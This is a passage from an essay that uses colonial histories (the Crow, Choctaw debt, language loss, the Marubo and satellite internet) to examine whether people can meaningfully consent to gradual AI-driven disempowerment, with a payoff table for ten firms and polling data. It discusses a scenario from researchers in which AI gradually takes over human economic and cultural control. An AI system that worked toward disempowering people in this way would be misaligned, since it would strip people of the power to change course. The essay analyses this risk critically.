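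People who grow up with AI might be content with less, as the tourists of 2007 were, but that wouldn't show that they had found new purposes. A child who has never written a story without a machine can't miss doing so, just as the tourists couldn't miss fish they had never seen. A better sign of new purposes than people saying they are happy would be that they take up difficult things and teach them to others.

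A slow transition would therefore make despair less likely, mostly by sparing people in the middle of their working lives. It would help the young less, and people might be calmer partly because they had forgotten what was lost. The transition may also not be slow. Soon after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, Woodhouse reported that David Krueger, who developed the disempowerment argument with Kulveit and colleagues, expected the whole process to take place over the next five years. Krueger is more pessimistic than most researchers. If he is right, though, the process would be gradual only in the sense that no single event marks the takeover, and AI would change people's lives faster than the reservation changed the lives of the Crow.

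### What colonized peoples chose

Not all colonial change was imposed by force. The Crow allied with the United States because the Sioux, a much larger people, had been pushing them out of the Powder River country, which the treaty of 1851 had recognized as Crow. Pretty Shield's husband, Goes Ahead, was one of the Crow who scouted for George Custer in 1876. Plenty Coups told Linderman that his people chose this side because it was the only course that might save their country, not because they loved the white man or hated the Sioux.

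The Crow made a real choice to ally with the Americans. They debated it and had reasons, and other nations in similar danger chose differently. But they agreed only to fight alongside the Americans. Nobody asked them to agree to the end of hunting, the ban on the Sun Dance or the boarding schools, and their consent to the alliance did not keep them from despair.

Many peoples also wanted European goods. In the eighteenth century, Choctaw hunters in what is now Mississippi sold deerskins for guns, cloth and alcohol. Each purchase was voluntary and many were sensible, since a man without a gun was vulnerable to neighbors who had one. As the deer grew scarce, the hunters fell into debt. In 1803 President Thomas Jefferson wrote to William Henry Harrison, the governor of the Indiana Territory, that he would be glad to see influential Native people "run in debt," because they would then give up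 land to pay. Two years later the Choctaw ceded about four million acres, and most of the money went to their creditors.

The historian Richard White's *The Roots of Dependency* (1983) treats this history as a gradual loss of independence. No hunter sold the land by buying a kettle, but together the purchases left the Choctaw hardly able to refuse to sell it. At least one powerful outsider had understood where the purchases were leading.

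### Who may regret a language that its speakers gave up

Parents who raise their children in a dominant language also make a choice, and linguists have argued for decades over how to judge it. In 1992 the journal *Language* published a set of papers urging linguists to help save endangered languages. Ladefoged (1992) objected in *Another view of endangered languages* that this would be irresponsible in some of the African countries where he had worked. Tanzania was trying to unite more than a hundred peoples through Swahili and saw tribalism as a threat to the nation.

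Ladefoged also described a man in Kenya who spoke Dahalo, a language with a few hundred speakers. The man said with a smile that his teenage sons understood Dahalo but spoke only Swahili. He was proud that they had been to school. Ladefoged asked who he was to say that the man was wrong.

Nancy Dorian, who had studied the Gaelic of Scottish fishing villages for many years, replied in 1993. She argued that linguists could not avoid politics by standing aside, because a dominant language gains when nobody supports its rivals. She also thought the father's smile showed only what one generation felt. Elsewhere, descendants who had become secure in the dominant language often wished their elders had passed on the old one.

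There is evidence for both views. Mufwene argues that linguists have focused on what speakers lose and said too little about what they gain or hope to gain. He notes that Irish migrant workers learned English because it was useful. Dorian herself attributes the loss of Gaelic among Sutherland's fishing families more to economic pressure than to loss of pride. In a survey of the field, Kruijt and Turin (2017) report that the linguist Gerrit Dimmendaal sympathizes with parents in poor areas who want their children to learn the national language. He thinks it "politically condescending" to require that research on a language include efforts to revive it.

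Earlier force can still shape a later choice. *Revitalising Indigenous Languages* quotes a US Commissioner of Indian Affairs who boasted in 1887 that no Indian pupil was permitted to study any language but English. The federal boarding schools left many pupils ashamed of their languages, and these pupils later raised their own children in English. A young Hualapai man explained that his father had not wanted him to learn Hualapai because the father had seen how hard school was for classmates who had learned it. His father made a loving and informed decision without any official involved, but he was responding to a problem that officials had created.

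In one well-known case of language loss, hardly anyone seems to have made a decision. *how a language dies*, a post on the blog Languagehat, quotes an account of Gapun, a village in Papua New Guinea that the anthropologist Don Kulick has studied since the 1980s. White overseers gave the village's men orders in Tok Pisin, the country's main common language. At home, the men used Tok Pisin to give orders to younger men and to their wives, and the women later did the same with small children. Over four generations, the villagers went from speaking several languages to speaking only one. Kulick found that parents still wanted their children to speak Taiap, the village's own language, and blamed the children when they didn't.

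Ladefoged was right that outsiders should not overrule the Dahalo father, but they can regret his choice without forbidding it. They may also reasonably ask whether a family had to choose between two languages, since children can usually learn both if nobody punishes them for it. Kruijt and Turin add that communities disagree internally and change their minds over time, so one father cannot consent for his neighbors, let alone his grandchildren.

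### The Marubo and satellite internet

The dispute has recently recurred over satellite internet. The Marubo, a people of about 2,000 who live along rivers in the Brazilian Amazon, got it in September 2023 after some of their leaders asked an American donor for antennas. When Jack Nicas of *The New York Times* visited the following year, people told him that they could now call for help quickly after a snakebite and keep in touch with distant relatives. They also complained that teenagers stared at their phones, that young men shared pornographic videos, and that the young were losing interest in making traditional body paint and jewelry. An elder who made some of these complaints asked him not to take the internet away.

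Other outlets turned this into a story about a tribe addicted to pornography, which Nicas had not written. The *Times* published a second article to correct them, and in 2025 the Marubo sued the *Times* and two other companies for defamation. They objected to being portrayed as a people who could not handle the internet. Their complaint is fair, since the same worries about teenagers and phones are common in São Paulo and Chicago.

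The elder's consent was better than most people's consent to a new technology. She had lived with and without the internet, knew its drawbacks, and still wanted it. The leaders could also limit its use, and did so by switching the antennas on for only a few hours on most days. It is unclear how long this will last. When the people who remember life before 2023 have died, nobody will be able to compare the two from experience, and by then people may have to be online all day for work, school and health care.

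### How everyone can choose an outcome that nobody wants

AI adoption starts with choices such as a student asking a chatbot to explain an equation, or a firm buying a program that answers customers' emails. The firm's competitors then have to follow or lose business. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the law adds to this pressure, because employers have to pay payroll taxes and meet safety rules for people but face few such requirements for AI systems.

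Suppose ten firms in a town each pay $1 million a year in wages, and the workers spend all of it in the town, a tenth at each firm. An AI company in another country offers to do the work of any firm's staff for $600,000 a year. A firm that accepts saves $400,000. Its former workers have no income, so they stop buying, and if nothing else changes, each of the ten firms loses $100,000 in sales.

| Other firms that have adopted AI | Change in a firm's yearly profit if it refuses | Change if it adopts |
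|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | +$300,000 |
| Four | −$400,000 | −$100,000 |
| All nine | −$900,000 | −$600,000 |

Each firm is $300,000 better off if it adopts, whatever the others do. So all ten adopt, each ends up $600,000 worse off than before, and their former workers lose all their wages.

Every owner in the town chose to adopt, but every owner would have voted for a rule that stopped all ten from doing so. The example assumes that the workers find no other income. If new jobs or payments from outside the town replaced more than 60 percent of the lost wages, the firms would gain by adopting together. The workers might even agree to this, although they would then depend on whoever made the payments. A rule for the ten firms would fail if competitors in the next town could undercut them. For the same reason, Kulveit and colleagues doubt that individual countries will hold back while their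 rivals use AI for defense and economic planning.

The AI company may have wanted the result, even though it came about through everyone else's separate choices. The company collects $6 million a year from the town and could have worked out the table in advance, as Jefferson worked out where Choctaw debts would lead.

People outside business face a milder form of the same pressure. As more conversation, news and entertainment pass through AI systems, Kulveit and colleagues expect that people who avoid these systems will be cut off from more of the culture. They compare this with the law, where a person can in theory manage without a lawyer but usually needs one.

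### What would count as consent

Someone might reply that people who keep using AI have accepted its consequences. John Locke made a similar argument about government in 1689, when he wrote that anyone who owns land in a country, or merely travels on its roads, tacitly consents to its laws. David Hume answered in 1748 that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives on small daily wages can't freely choose to leave. He compared the argument to saying that a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship, although he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he jumped.

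An owner who adopts after nine competitors have done so is in much the same position as Hume's passenger. In the 1970s the philosopher A. John Simmons set out conditions under which silence counts as consent. People must know that someone is asking for their agreement, they must have time and an easy way to object, and objecting must not harm them too much. A person who tries a chatbot for fun meets the last two conditions. But nobody has told her that using it could count as agreeing to a world without jobs, so she consents to very little by using it.

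A more troubling possibility is that people will sincerely approve because they have adjusted their wishes to what is left. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster named this after the fox in Aesop's fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The translator in Lisbon might say after a few years that she never much liked translating. She might be right, and assuming otherwise would be insulting, which is Dimmendaal's objection to telling parents what they ought to want. One test is to offer her the old option again on fair terms and see if she takes it. The Marubo elder passed a test of this kind when she chose between two lives she had known, but the translator may never be offered one.

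People may also lack the concepts to understand what they are agreeing to. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that humans serve ants and do only what ants would want. In one story, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters and release them beside the colonies. The ants can't object because they can't grasp what a farm is. In another, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and decides to put some of them on very fast spaceships. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants who understood physics would no longer be ants as we know them.

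The parallel with consent is only partial, because he is writing about how to instruct an AI far more intelligent than people. A bookkeeper can understand what it means to lose her job and receive a monthly payment. She is much less able to judge a culture that AI systems have shaped for fifty years, in which she might not recognize her grandchildren's idea of a good life. Their approval of that culture would not show that she would have agreed to it.

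Plenty Coups faced a version of this problem. He had no idea what a good Crow life would be without the buffalo, so he could not have consented to it. He agreed instead to a way of proceeding, which was to listen and learn as the chickadee did, and he kept trying to correct the results in meetings with senators and in the tribal council. People can reasonably agree to a future they can't imagine if they keep the power to change course. The owner in the ten-firm town can't change course alone, because going back to human workers would cost her another $300,000 a year.

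### What people say when pollsters ask

Polls don't suggest that people have agreed to advanced AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of American adults published in September 2025, 50 percent said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. About six in ten wanted more control over AI in their lives.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, put a narrower question to about 2,000 American adults that autumn. Sixty-four percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was shown to be safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent favored fast development with little regulation. The institute has an interest in this result, and most respondents had probably not thought much about superhuman AI before the survey.

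In October 2025 the institute also published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it. The ban would last until there was both broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely and "strong public buy-in." Under the second condition, even a safe superintelligence would need the public's consent.

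Meanwhile people kept using the products. Pew found in 2025 that about a third of American adults had tried ChatGPT, twice as many as two years earlier. This doesn't necessarily mean that their worries are shallow or that their behavior shows what they really want, because people can sincerely oppose adoption and still adopt, as the owners in the ten-firm town would. People who use a tool are deciding for themselves, while people who answer a poll about superhuman AI are saying what everyone should do. The polls are therefore better evidence on consent to the overall result, though still weak, because respondents give up nothing by answering and their answers bind no one.

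### Whether consent would prevent despair

Research on retirement suggests that people cope better with the end of work when they have chosen it. Eric Bonsang and Tobias Klein (2012) found in German survey data that people who retired voluntarily were about as satisfied with their lives as before, while those forced to retire became less satisfied. Part of the difference may come from what forced them out, such as a factory closing, and from the income they lost.

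Most displaced workers would not have chosen displacement in this sense. A bookkeeper's employer, for example, decides whether to buy the software that replaces her. Even if she had used AI happily for years, or voted for a government that welcomed it, she would not have consented to losing her job. Similarly, the Crow chose an alliance with the United States and ended up on a reservation.

Continuing control may protect people more than an original agreement does. Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde (1998) compared youth suicide in nearly 200 First Nations communities in British Columbia between 1987 and 1992. They counted how many of six kinds of control or continuity each community had, including self-government, efforts to secure its land, and control of its own schools and health services. Communities with all six had no youth suicides in those years, while those with none had a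 rate of 137.5 per 100,000. None of these peoples had agreed to colonization, so consent at the start can't explain the difference.

Communities that were already doing well may have found it easier to win self-government. Davis raises a similar doubt about studies that link learning an ancestral language to lower rates of suicide and addiction. In small communities, a few deaths also change the rate a great deal. Even so, the gap is very large, and it fits what the Crow did with their tribal council and lawyers.

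Consent also affects whom people blame. Plenty Coups could blame white men who broke their own laws. The young Hualapai man's loss came through his father's decision, and the parents in Gapun blamed their children. A society that had adopted AI freely would have no conqueror to resent. Its members might blame the AI companies, or each other and themselves. The translator who showed her clients how to use the software that replaced her could find blaming herself harder to bear than a plain injustice.

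Despair therefore doesn't become much less likely just because people would adopt AI through a series of choices. There would be no oppressor, but people still wouldn't have a say in the result, and colonized peoples also made many choices on the way to their losses. Despair would become less likely if people could still reverse course after seeing the consequences. In the ten-firm town, that would require a rule binding all the owners and their competitors in the next town.
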